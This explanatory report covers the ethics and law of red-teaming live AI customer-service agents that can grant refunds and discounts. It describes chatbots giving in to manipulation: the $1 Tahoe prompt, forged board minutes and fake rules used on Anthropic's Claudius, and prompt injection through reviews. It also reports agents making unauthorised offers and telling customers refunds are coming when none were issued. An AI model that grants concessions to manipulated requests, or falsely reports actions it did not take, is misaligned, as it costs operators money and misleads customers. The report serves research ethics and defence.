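# The ethics of red-teaming live commercial systems without claiming the benefits obtained

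## What is being tested, and what counts as a benefit

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers now use it for attempts to make a model misbehave. Much of this work happens on copies that nobody depends on. In a live test, the tester works on the service that customers are using, and the company bears the consequences of whatever the service does in response.

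In some live tests, the tester tries to get a shop's chatbot or checkout system to grant a refund, discount, credit, upgrade, replacement or gift, all of which this report calls "concessions". Often the tester doesn't want the concession itself. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a chatbot would give $100 to anyone with a sad enough story. Once the chatbot does so, the researcher has the answer, but also has $100 they didn't want.

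More money is now at stake in such conversations. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has launched customer-service agents that process refunds. *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an AI agent on the customer's side, which phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls.

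### How a conversation becomes a refund

A plain chatbot only produces text, while a customer-service agent is a language model that can also use tools. A tool is a command to another computer system that the model can trigger by writing it in a fixed format. The operator is the company that offers the service and bears the cost of its promises. It supplies a written policy (refunds within 30 days, say) and a list of tools.

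Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The model receives the message, the policy and the list of tools, and produces either a reply or a tool call. If it calls the refund tool, ordinary software passes the call to the payment system, which issues the refund and records it in the company's accounts. The result goes back to the model, which writes the customer a reply. No employee has to see any of this. Researchers treat this arrangement as standard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), for example, uses as its baseline a single model that follows the service policy, talks to the customer and operates the company's tools directly.

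The documentation for Fin, an agent sold by the software company Intercom, shows what those tools are like. *Add Data connectors for Fin AI Agent*, by Beth-Ann Sher of Intercom, explains that each tool is a request to an outside system. The operator configures the request, and Fin selects when to use it. The ready-made tools that Sher lists in *Use Data connector templates* can refund an order, issue a gift card, create a one-time discount code as a goodwill gesture, or apply a coupon for a subscriber who is about to cancel.

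Most of the tools that change an order or a payment come with an instruction to explain the change and wait for the customer to confirm it. Three of the tools for Shopify, a platform for online shops, lack that step unless the operator adds it (one of them creates refunds). On BigCommerce, another shop platform, the operator sets the value of coupons and gift certificates in advance, and Fin cannot change it. So what someone can persuade a chatbot to give them depends a good deal on settings they cannot see.

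The stranger also cannot see whether the system's replies match the accounts. Intercom warns in *Access and availability* that Fin does not recover on its own when a tool times out or returns an error, and that without instructions for that case it may give replies that have no basis in its configuration. A customer could therefore read that a refund is on its way when there is no refund.

People who build tests for these agents check what the agent says separately from what it does. In τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated airline and retail tasks, an agent passes only if the database ends in exactly the right state and its replies contain the required information (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The grader in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which covers phone agents for a payment-card service, compares the agent's recorded actions with what it told the caller. The simulated customer in *CRM-Agent-Bench*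 (2026) sees only the agent's reply, not the tool calls or the database. An outsider testing a live service has the same limited view and no grader to check the database afterwards, so they have to guess whether the agent did what it said.

### Four stages, and one $100 refund

"The chatbot gave me a refund" can describe four different situations. A benefit is *offered* when the service has promised it in words, and *issued* when the company's systems have created it as a refund, a code or a card with a balance. It is *redeemed* when someone has exchanged it for value, and *kept* when that person has not given it back.

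Suppose a customer buys $100 headphones by card from a shop that uses the payment processor Stripe, and that Stripe's fee on the sale is $3, which leaves the shop with $97. The customer then persuades the chatbot to refund the full price without asking for the headphones back.

| Stage | What has happened | Shop's balance from this order | Who can still undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | The chatbot has written that it will refund $100 | $97 | The accounts hold nothing to undo |
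| Issued | The refund tool has run, and $100 has left the shop's balance | −$3 | The shop, briefly, for some card refunds |
| Redeemed | The $100 has reached the customer's account | −$3 | The customer, by paying it back |
| Kept | The customer has both the $100 and the headphones | −$3 | The shop, if it can recover the money |

According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe takes a refund out of the merchant's available balance and does not return the fee on the original sale, and the customer sees the credit roughly five to ten business days later.

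As the third column shows, the shop loses its money at the second stage, and nothing that happens afterwards increases the loss. A tester may truthfully say that they never spent the refund, but the shop recovers its loss only if the money is returned.

The $3 deserves a second look too. A shop pays that fee on any genuine sale. If the tester bought the headphones only in order to ask for a refund, however, there would have been no sale and no fee without the test, and the shop is $3 down even if the headphones come back unopened. (There is an exception. Some refunds made very soon after the purchase go through as a reversal, which cancels the charge, and Stripe withholds no fee for those.)

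Other benefits move through the stages differently. A gift card stays at *issued* until someone spends it, and the operator can disable it before then; the Fin catalogue includes a tool for this. A discount code is worth nothing until checkout. A card refund reaches the customer without any further step on their part. This complicates the idea of "not claiming" a benefit, because a tester who does nothing leaves a coupon unclaimed but still receives a refund.

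### The one-dollar Chevrolet

The best-known case stopped at the first stage. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. White asked it for computer code, got it, and posted the screenshots, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Others then tried the chatbot, including Chris Bakke, who told it to agree with everything and call every answer legally binding. He then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. The model's list price started at $58,195, according to VentureBeat.

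Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* reported that Bakke closed the chat without taking the deal. Business Insider remarked in passing that the offer was not legally binding, but no court has ruled on it. Whether a chatbot's promise binds the company is a question of contract law, and the answer is less obvious for a believable price than for a silly one.

The same chatbot also offered believable prices. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* reports that another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager of the dealership and bargained a used Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300 plus some extras. A human salesperson might well have agreed to that discount of about 7%, so nobody reading only the final offer would have suspected a trick.

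The case also shows that several companies can be involved in one chatbot. The dealership was the operator. Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, was the vendor that supplied the chatbot. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT produced the replies, was the model provider. General Motors had none of these roles, though its brand was in all the headlines. It told GM Authority that dealers had adopted the tool independently and that questions about it should go to them (*GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1*, 2023).

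Nobody got a Tahoe for one dollar, but the episode still disrupted the businesses involved. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, learned of it on a Sunday from an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and the company shut down the dealership's bot. VentureBeat reported that other affected dealers had begun to disable theirs.

Fullpath also benefited, because it got a weekend of free tests of its defences on a scale few companies see, though even fewer would have asked for them in this form. Fullpath (2023) counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things, said that 99% of them had failed, and announced new measures against the rest. The company was defending its own product, and the remaining 1% is still about 30 successes, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused.

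### The customer, the tester and the abuser

Bakke was joking, and the joke can hardly be called research. That makes little difference to the operator, because three quite different people can type the same words into the same chat window.

In 2026 a man in Toronto bargained with "Quinn", a BMW dealership's chatbot, over the buy-back price of his car, and Quinn offered a sum that matched his outstanding loan. The dealership withdrew the offer, then honoured it after the press took an interest. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes the price as inflated and a mistake. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) takes the opposite view. Either way, it is ordinary for a customer to haggle and to want to keep the result.

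The second is the tester, who may be a researcher, a journalist, a security professional, or now an AI agent working for one of them. The tester wants to know whether the service would grant the concession.

The third person wants the money, and people were doing this long before chatbots. In *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021) studied what they call concession abuse, in which a scammer deceives a customer-service representative into giving a refund or replacement and never returns the goods. Their data end in February 2020 and the representatives were human, so the numbers are out of date. The pattern is still useful to know about because people were already selling the deception as a service to buyers who could not manage it themselves.

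The researchers collected about 559,000 discussion threads from four underground forums. They labelled 4,000 by hand, 1,000 from each forum, and trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest. Roughly 57,000 threads concerned the refund trade. The team identified 2,251 sellers in those threads, and the sellers' advertisements named 264 merchants as targets. A seller typically charged between 15% and 30% of the order's value, with a minimum of $30 to $50, so the refund on the $100 headphones would have cost the buyer at least $30.

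Losses were harder to measure. The team joined one well-known seller's Telegram group and reviewed about three months of refund confirmations that satisfied buyers had posted there. Of 227 screenshots, 85 showed an amount, and these totaled $81,159. The true figure for that seller could well be higher, since the rest hid the amount and many buyers presumably posted nothing. Screenshots are also easy to fake, but two large American merchants checked their own records and confirmed several of the refunds.

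The sellers worked hard to look like good customers. They preferred accounts with a long order history and few past claims, and their tutorials recommended politeness. Sun and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for retailers, who need to be generous to customers with real complaints but cannot easily tell them from the fakes. A tester who invents a broken parcel adds another fake complaint. Until the refund tool runs, that tester has done what a scammer does, and the logs of the two conversations could be identical.

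They differ in what they intend and what they do next, and computer security has some customs that make the difference visible to the company. In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws under set rules and pays for valid reports. A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or a government, not to pursue testers who keep to stated conditions. Responsible disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and leaving time for a fix before publishing it. The Watsonville crowd posted straight to social media, and Fullpath found out from a traffic alert and a tweet.

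Many testers would add a simpler rule, which is not to take the benefit. Scammers are after the refund, so a tester who ends up without one has at least not profited from the deception. But this rule may not be enough, because a test can harm a company even if the tester takes nothing. The headphone shop lost its $100 before the customer had received a cent, and Fullpath lost part of its Sunday over a car that nobody tried to collect.

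## When a live test is needed and when a copy will do

The headphone shop would still have its $100 if the tester had tried the same story elsewhere. A tester has roughly four places to choose from, each closer to the real service and putting more people at risk than the one before. The first is a simulated shop, where the customers, orders and money are all invented. The second is the tester's own installation of the software that real shops use. The third is a live service whose operator has agreed to the test, and the fourth is a live service whose operator has not.

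### A simulated shop

A simulated shop can be very simple. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, prepared 100 scripts in which a customer tries to get something the rules forbid. They covered ten kinds of service, from airline support to a car dealer's chatbot. Zhang ran them on five language models and kept only the first reply. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer. Airline support gave in about 56% of the time and the hotel desk about 28%, while the three most resistant services gave in between 2% and 6% of the time. By model, the adjusted rates ran from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. (Both judges were also among the five models on trial, which is a little awkward.)

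Zhang's models had no tools, so they could offer a refund but not issue one. A simulation needs a database to show whether an agent would act. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) adapted the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and counted a success only when the agent carried out a particular forbidden action, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Their attacker was a team of language models that used the company's full policy to plan its story. In 20 airline cases, it succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 70% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer with no strategy.

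In 30 retail cases, the same attacker succeeded against GPT-4o only 2.5% of the time. The retail agents had a much simpler rule to follow, which was to check the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, so the result doesn't show that shops are safer than airlines.

Few real customers can see a company's internal rules, so *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hides them from its simulated customer, who has to find the limits through conversation and adjust to each reply. The benchmark has 33 tools and 2,852 tasks, built from 17 kinds of scenario. In one, the customer wants a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. A matching honest customer wants the refund on a gift card they already have.

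Across six models, the failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral-Large-3. Those figures overstate how often the attacker succeeded, because they include conversations in which the agent refused the forbidden request but then failed to complete a permitted one. When the customer began with an unrelated, honest request, the failure rate rose to between 42% and 66%. The refund sellers who preferred accounts with a long, clean history may have been relying on a similar tendency in human staff. Two added defences lowered the failure rate by only 8 to 9 percentage points on average.

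No company loses money in any of this. The attack methods could still help a scammer, so Nakash and colleagues withhold some details, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues want the terms of release to prohibit unauthorised testing.

In some ways the simulation is also the better experiment. The tester can see the database, repeat a conversation, swap one model for another, and compare each liar with an honest customer. Repetition matters because a chatbot that gives in 28% of the time will still refuse three independent attempts in a row about 37% of the time (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72). Someone who tries a live service three times and is refused each time has therefore learned very little.

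A simulated shop cannot reveal anything about a particular company. *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) reports attacks on 24 language models set up as bank assistants, with success rates from 1% to over 64%. Despite the title, none of them was a bank's own chatbot. Leal, who works for the outsourcing provider TELUS Digital, adds that many deployments lack the logs and escalation that regulators expect. That may well be true, but testing a model cannot establish it because it is a claim about banks.

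### The tester's own installation

A tester can get closer to live conditions by installing a product that real companies use. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a small example in which the security company built its own travel agent with Microsoft's no-code tool for making AI agents. Tenable gave the agent fake customers, then prompted it to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent had permission to edit bookings, including their prices.

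Anyone building with the same tool should know this. But Tenable chose those permissions itself. A real travel company might have locked the price, as Fin's operators do when they set the value of a BigCommerce coupon in advance.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, worked on a far larger scale and repeatedly had to decide what they could do on other people's websites. They studied 17 ready-made plugins that add a chatbot to a website, and found them on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. The team first installed each plugin on its own test site and filled the site with product pages. Eight of the plugins accepted a conversation record from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. Fifteen could collect text from a website without separating the shop's own words from its customers' reviews, so a hostile review might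 steer the chatbot.

The researchers couldn't tell from their own site whether real shops had exposed their chatbots to reviews. They picked 100 online shops at random, found 36 that displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and asked each of those shops' chatbots at most five questions about existing complaints. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, which was enough to establish the exposure without planting a hostile review on a real site.

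The researchers did the planting in a local simulation with 11 models, where they could also change one setting at a time. In one set of runs, they inserted messages that posed as the operator's instructions. OpenAI's models then wrote code for the visitor 98% of the time under lax instructions and 24% of the time under instructions that explicitly banned coding. Under the stricter instructions, however, misuse of a tool that sends notifications rose from 30% to 60%. A tester would find this very hard to discover from outside a live site, because they cannot change the operator's instructions.

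The team was most cautious about tools. By April 2025, 144 chatbots using the most popular plugin had tools switched on, and 42 of them had custom tools defined by the site's own developers, for jobs such as tracking orders. Questioning a live chatbot about its tools might trigger one and change something permanently, so the researchers read what the plugin already revealed in the page's code. They thought the custom tools were likely targets but left them out of their experiments, because nobody could assess them without invasive probing. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in refunds, because a refund tool may well be one of those custom tools.

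In one part of the study, the researchers exploited a flaw on live sites. To learn what hidden instructions real operators give their chatbots, they used the unchecked conversation record to extract them from 219 of 300 sites. They supplied contact details and a way to opt out, kept to temporary sessions, and reported the flaw through the plugin maker's bug bounty. Still, an opt-out isn't consent, and site owners can object only if they notice the visit.

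It is hard to say whether this step was necessary. About 76% of the instructions were minor variations on ready-made templates, including the plugin's own, so reading the templates would have given a fair idea of most of them. But Kaya and colleagues could not have known that beforehand, and they used the results to make their simulation realistic.

### Is only the live system realistic?

Testing a copy sometimes works as well as testing the live system. Xiao, Killian and colleagues showed this with smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain (a public shared ledger). They copied the ledger as it stood at a chosen moment and let AI agents steal from the copy. Together, ten models found ways to exploit 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, taking $550.1 million in simulated money.

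In October 2025 the team ran two of the models on copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in the simulation. The team found no way to contact the developer of one contract, and four days after the agents found its flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The attack was bad for the contract's users, but it leaves little doubt that the copy was accurate.

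The copy was so accurate because everything that decides the outcome is public. Anyone can read the code and the balances, and no employee has to approve a transfer. With a shop's chatbot, what decides the outcome is mostly hidden from a tester. The operator may run a filter that checks every price before the customer sees it, send refunds above $50 to a manager, or have staff review odd claims. Attacks will succeed too often on a copy that lacks these safeguards. They could also succeed too rarely, for example if the tester added a confirmation step that the shop doesn't have.

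Simulated customers are a weak point too. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a sales benchmark that tested the same models on two different simulated customers. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The objection to copies has some force for shops, but only for some claims. The lack of a manager in the copy matters a great deal if the claim is that a shop pays out, but much less if the claim is that one model accepts a false story more readily than another.

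### A live service with the operator's consent

Tannenbaum's own study used real shoppers. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors. Some got no sales agent, some got Javo (operated by Tannenbaum's company), and some got an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and filters. Twenty of the sites also had human chat staff.

The main question was which agent sold more, but auditors also looked for unauthorised offers, meaning any discount, bundle, upgrade or term the site had not allowed. They read a random sample of 2,000 conversations from each AI agent and 1,000 from the human staff, plus every conversation that a monitor or a complaint had flagged. The GPT-5.2 agent had made three unauthorised offers and Javo had made none.

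The fact that all three offers came from the GPT-5.2 agent is weak evidence that Javo is safer. If both agents were equally prone to such offers, this would happen by chance one time in eight. Javo may also have made such offers outside the sample. Finding none in a random sample of 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or nearly 700 of the 452,000 visitors who talked to Javo, though the monitors would presumably have caught some of those.

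The count, which looks tiny beside the failure rates in TACT-Bench, measures something different. These visitors were ordinary shoppers, and presumably few of them were trying to cheat. The trial gives some idea of how often a normal customer gets an offer that the shop never approved, but not of what a determined liar could get.

Consent made the trial safer. An agent had to stop on any site where more than 0.1% of a week's conversations contained an unauthorised offer. An average site had about 200 conversations a week with each agent, so a single such offer would have been enough. Two sites paused under this rule, for five site-days in total. The agents also had no tool for creating discounts, so customers could not redeem an unauthorised offer unless the shop chose to honour it.

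The site owners consented in writing, and the 59 human sales staff consented to the use of their transcripts with identifying details removed. Visitors had only each site's privacy notice and consent banner, so a shopper who received a false discount offer had probably never thought of the visit as an experiment. Tannenbaum claims no external ethics approval.

### A live service without consent

Many of the 100 sites came through Tannenbaum's own network of clients and agencies, and any test that depends on consent will have a similar selection problem. A company with poor controls has a good reason to refuse. If testers examine only willing companies, the public may never hear about the others, which is probably the best argument for testing without permission.

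A test without permission can show what a stranger gets from one company on one day, but usually not why or how often it happens, or whether the company's account records match what the chatbot said. The test may also burden the operator, its staff and other customers without their consent.

Some of these tests also show less about the company than they seem to. When Chris Bakke got a Watsonville car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a Tahoe, people mostly learned that a bot running on ChatGPT might agree to anything if told to, which he could have found out without using the dealer's live chatbot.

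### The necessity test

Before testing a live system, a tester should be able to state exactly which claim requires it and the least intrusive step that would establish that claim.

| Claim | Least intrusive step |
|---|---|
| One model believes false stories more readily than another | Run both in a simulated shop |
| A vendor's software lets a chatbot change prices | Install the software and invent the customers |
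| A shop's chatbot draws on customer reviews | Ask it about a review that is already there |
| Ordinary customers receive offers the shop never approved | Ask the shop to audit its own conversations |
| A shop's chatbot promises refunds that its policy forbids | Ask for one on the live service, with consent if possible, and stop at the promise |
| A shop pays such refunds | Let one small refund go through, with consent if possible |

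The cost of a test depends heavily on the wording of the claim. To publish that the headphone shop refunds *anyone* who reports a broken parcel, the tester would need dozens of refunds at $100 each, and even then "anyone" would be an exaggeration. To publish that "the shop paid a refund without asking for proof", the tester needs only one refund, and it could be for a $5 cable instead of the headphones, unless the question is whether a manager checks larger sums. Publishing that "the chatbot promised a refund" may not require any refunds.

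A live test of a refund chatbot may take no money from the company, but the tester cannot count on that. Some refund tools have no confirmation step, so the chatbot can promise the money and send it in the same turn. A tester who plans to stop at the promise needs to know beforehand whether the system allows that, and often only the operator can tell them.

A company can easily dismiss any result from a copy by saying that its real filters would have caught the problem. That reply is fair if the company will run the tester's script on its own test system and share the results. If it won't, the tester has a much stronger case for testing the live system, but only on the one point still in dispute.

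## Who can give permission, and who reviews the test

A tester with a good reason to use the live service still risks somebody else's money, so they need to know whose agreement would cover that risk. The operator, vendor and model provider behind a single chat window may be three separate companies, and each can agree only to a test of its own part.

### Three permissions for one conversation

| Company | What it can permit | What it cannot permit |
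|---|---|---|
| Operator | Invented complaints to its own chatbot, and refunds from its own balance | Attacks on the vendor's servers, or breaches of the model provider's usage rules |
| Vendor | Attacks on its own software | Refunds from a shop's balance |
| Model provider | Attempts to make its model misbehave | Use of a shop's refund tool |

The operator's permission matters most in a refund test because the operator pays the refund. But a vendor may run chatbots for hundreds of shops on the same servers, so a test that overloads those servers would also affect shops that hadn't agreed to it. The vendor's permission may not be enough either. The plugin maker that accepted Kaya and colleagues' report couldn't consent on behalf of the 219 site owners whose hidden instructions the researchers had extracted.

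HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other firms, offers its clients a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* to adopt. The statement covers AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and in it the company declares that it is "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems". The word "controls" is open to interpretation. A shop that rents its chatbot controls the refund policy and the refund tool but not the model. The shop's permission probably covers asking for a refund but may not cover extracting the vendor's hidden instructions, even though the tester types both requests into the same box.

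OpenAI has a bug bounty for flaws in its own systems, but its permission would not cover taking $100 from a headphone shop. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has bounty terms for reports that affect another company. It may share the substance of a report with that company, but only after notifying the researcher and getting the company's commitment not to take legal action. This is useful protection, but it comes after the test, which the other company never agreed to.

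Permission also has to come from somebody entitled to give it. A security manager can usually approve a test of the website but perhaps not a financial loss, and a support worker can probably approve neither. The chatbot may well agree to take part if the tester explains the plan, but its agreement doesn't count as permission, because the reason for the test is that the chatbot may agree to things the company wouldn't.

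### What a bug bounty allows

Many testers get permission through a bug bounty, in which a company agrees in advance to testing by anyone who follows its published terms. Those terms usually specify which systems they may test, whose accounts they may use, how far they may go to prove a flaw, and what they may publish.

Suppose the headphone shop has a bounty that lists its website and checkout. The chatbot appears on the website but runs on the vendor's servers, so the tester can't assume that the list includes it. HackerOne tells its clients that adopting a safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope, so having one wouldn't settle whether the chatbot is included. HackerOne also turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary software by default in new programmes, but clients have to opt in to the one for AI. A shop could therefore display a safe harbour badge without having an AI safe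 harbour for its chatbot.

Bug bounty programs commonly restrict testers to accounts they created themselves or whose owners have agreed. In a refund test, for example, the tester could buy a pair of headphones and complain only about that order. Programs also commonly call for the least proof that will show the flaw, so if one refund is enough, the tester has to justify collecting any more.

Permission is less clear when a test could lose a shop money. Much of the standard language in bug bounty terms concerns damaged systems and stolen data, so a tester cannot infer from it that a shop will accept the loss of $100. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline or anything the rules don't address. A tester could ask the shop how much it is willing to lose, whether a discount code must stay unredeemed, and how it wants to reverse a card refund. If the shop won't answer,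 the tester doesn't have permission to lose its money, regardless of what the shop has agreed to about its software.

HackerOne's AI terms require testers to work in a way designed to avoid "any harm to individuals or the public". IBM (2025) uses nearly the same wording for its own systems but extends it to "individuals, the public, and IBM". A $100 refund harms the company that pays it but no customer, so a tester would have a weaker case under IBM's wording. HackerOne's list of conduct that may fall outside its AI terms includes "unnecessary damage to systems", but calling a refund damage to a system would be a stretch.

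IBM's definition also covers only people who access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing. Someone who also hopes to keep the refund presumably isn't covered. HackerOne's definition for ordinary software uses the same word, but its definition for AI requires that testers use what they learn "primarily" for security or safety. That difference is not a safe basis for keeping the money. HackerOne treats withholding findings until the company pays as a likely breach, and a tester who keeps a refund while discussing a reward is in a similar position.

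Secrecy terms are a bigger obstacle for journalists than for security professionals. Many programmes forbid publication without the company's agreement, and some private ones forbid testers even to mention that the programme exists. A security professional who wants the flaw fixed may not mind, but a reporter who accepts such terms may get permission for the test and then be unable to publish the story.

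Testers who accept the terms of a bounty program can earn good money. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports more than $50,000 in bounties for flaws in such agents, earned over a few weekends. Unlike a refund that a tester talks an agent into giving, a bounty is a payment the company has decided to make.

### When is an unauthorised chat a crime?

A tester without permission usually breaks the website's terms of service, which often forbid giving false information. The main US federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. For years, researchers worried that the law might cover breaking a website's terms.

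The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered that worry in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists, wanted to find out whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs and compare the rankings. They would label every fake profile and posting as fake and pay any fees the sites charged, but they admitted that the plan would still break the sites' terms.

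Judge John Bates concluded that violating a website's terms of service would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Terms of service are long, change often, and may be behind a link that nobody opens, so they give people poor notice of what could send them to prison. Bates also objected to letting private companies define crimes, which would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction".

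The Supreme Court then narrowed the law for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a number plate for money. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held by six votes to three that someone exceeds authorised access when they obtain information from areas of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren had not done this, because he was allowed into the database, even though he used it for a bad reason.

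The Court described this as whether the gates are up or down. A shop's public chat window looks like an open gate, and a tester who lies about a broken parcel has not gone through a closed one. The answer is much less clear if the chatbot reveals another customer's address. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only technology can. The digital-rights group EFF reads the rest of the opinion as a sign that companies won't easily close gates through clever terms of service.

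In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its definition of such research closely resembles the one IBM later used, but omits the reference to harm to the company. The department also listed conduct that is not enough for a charge on its own, including creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites and violating an access restriction in the terms of service. It warned that calling something research is "not a free pass", and gave the example of people who find flaws to extort the owners.

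This helps a refund tester less than it might seem to. *Sandvig* is a trial-court decision in a case that Judge Bates ultimately dismissed as moot, and the researchers' lawyers concede in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* summary that it was "just one judge's opinion". Bates noted that breaking terms of service may still have civil consequences. He also declined to decide what happens once a company has sent a particular person a letter telling them to stop, so a tester who continues after such a letter takes a larger risk.

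The Justice Department's policy guides only federal prosecutors, and it has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, according to an analysis on JD Supra. It also protects only the study of a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a shop might argue that an overgenerous chatbot is neither. Finally, the policy concerns hacking, not fraud. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) describe in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* how they resolved the question of unauthorised access when planning a study of age checks, but then found that fraud law was the real difficulty.

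### Safe harbours for AI research

Researchers who study AI models have asked for clearer protection, and the best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre and colleagues (2024). They examined the policies of seven leading developers and, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies' terms blocked safety research, and researchers who reported flaws risked losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise to permit good-faith testing and protect researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued to policymakers that the threat of a ban discourages researchers from demonstrating flaws.

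HackerOne (2026) launched its AI terms in January 2026. A company that adopts them promises good-faith researchers a limited exemption from terms of service that would get in the way of their research. It also promises not to sue or report them and, if someone else takes legal action against them, to state on request that the research was in good faith. The definition of research includes the study of an "unintended outcome", a term that fits an unwanted refund much better than "vulnerability" does.

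Longpre's group would probably still object that none of the three promises mentions account suspensions, though the exemption from terms of service may prevent some of them. However, HackerOne holds that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne sells these programmes and so benefits when they spread, but a written promise is still useful to a tester.

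Britain has moved more slowly. In May 2026 the government announced that it would update the Computer Misuse Act, which dates from 1990. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plans, that the new defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation held by about 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the profession. They would have to do the work themselves and stop as soon as they found a flaw.

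Talking to a chatbot isn't scanning, so this defence apparently wouldn't protect even an accredited refund tester. The plans also left open whether tests by an AI agent would count as the researcher's own work. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final law may be broader.

Rules differ across the European Union. The British industry sources in The Record's article consider Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium less restrictive than the UK, and CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* cites Portugal as an example of reform. Portugal's exemption, adopted in 2025, excludes researchers who seek an economic advantage beyond their normal professional pay. A tester who kept a refund would presumably have trouble meeting that condition.

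### The newsroom that emptied a vending machine

A test in late 2025 illustrates how much consent changes. Anthropic had let a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its offices, where employees tried to talk it out of its money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the novelty eventually wore off and the staff's attacks slowed. The company therefore invited *The Wall Street Journal* to take over the attacks. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs built the equipment and handled the setup.

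Joanna Stern, who ran the test at the newspaper, described the result in an article that To Vima republished. Claudius was strict while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius had a starting balance of $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase. It still bought a PlayStation 5, along with wine and a live fish, and the journalists got all of these free.

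Anthropic and Andon Labs then supplied a newer model and a second AI agent to act as its boss. This worked for a while, until a reporter produced forged board minutes that suspended the boss's powers, and everything became free again.

Stern wrote that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red at one point, while the original headline put the loss at "hundreds of dollars". The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may account for the difference. Neither Stern nor Anthropic says who covered the loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* lists both the newspaper and Andon Labs as allegedly harmed, but that classification is based on Stern's article, not on anyone's accounts.

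Anthropic, Andon Labs and the newspaper all knowingly took part in the test, which matters for its ethics. The journalists lied, forged documents and ate the stock, and Anthropic's head of red-teaming praised their eloquence. If they had done the same to the café downstairs without its consent, the café would have had good reason to call the police.

The arrangement still left out whoever sold the PlayStation, who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment and presumably had to process the return. Consent also affected what the test could show, because Anthropic chose the model. It told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its ordinary users get, so the results are little evidence of how easily a reporter could empty a commercial shop that runs on Claude.

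### Why an ethics board may wave the test through

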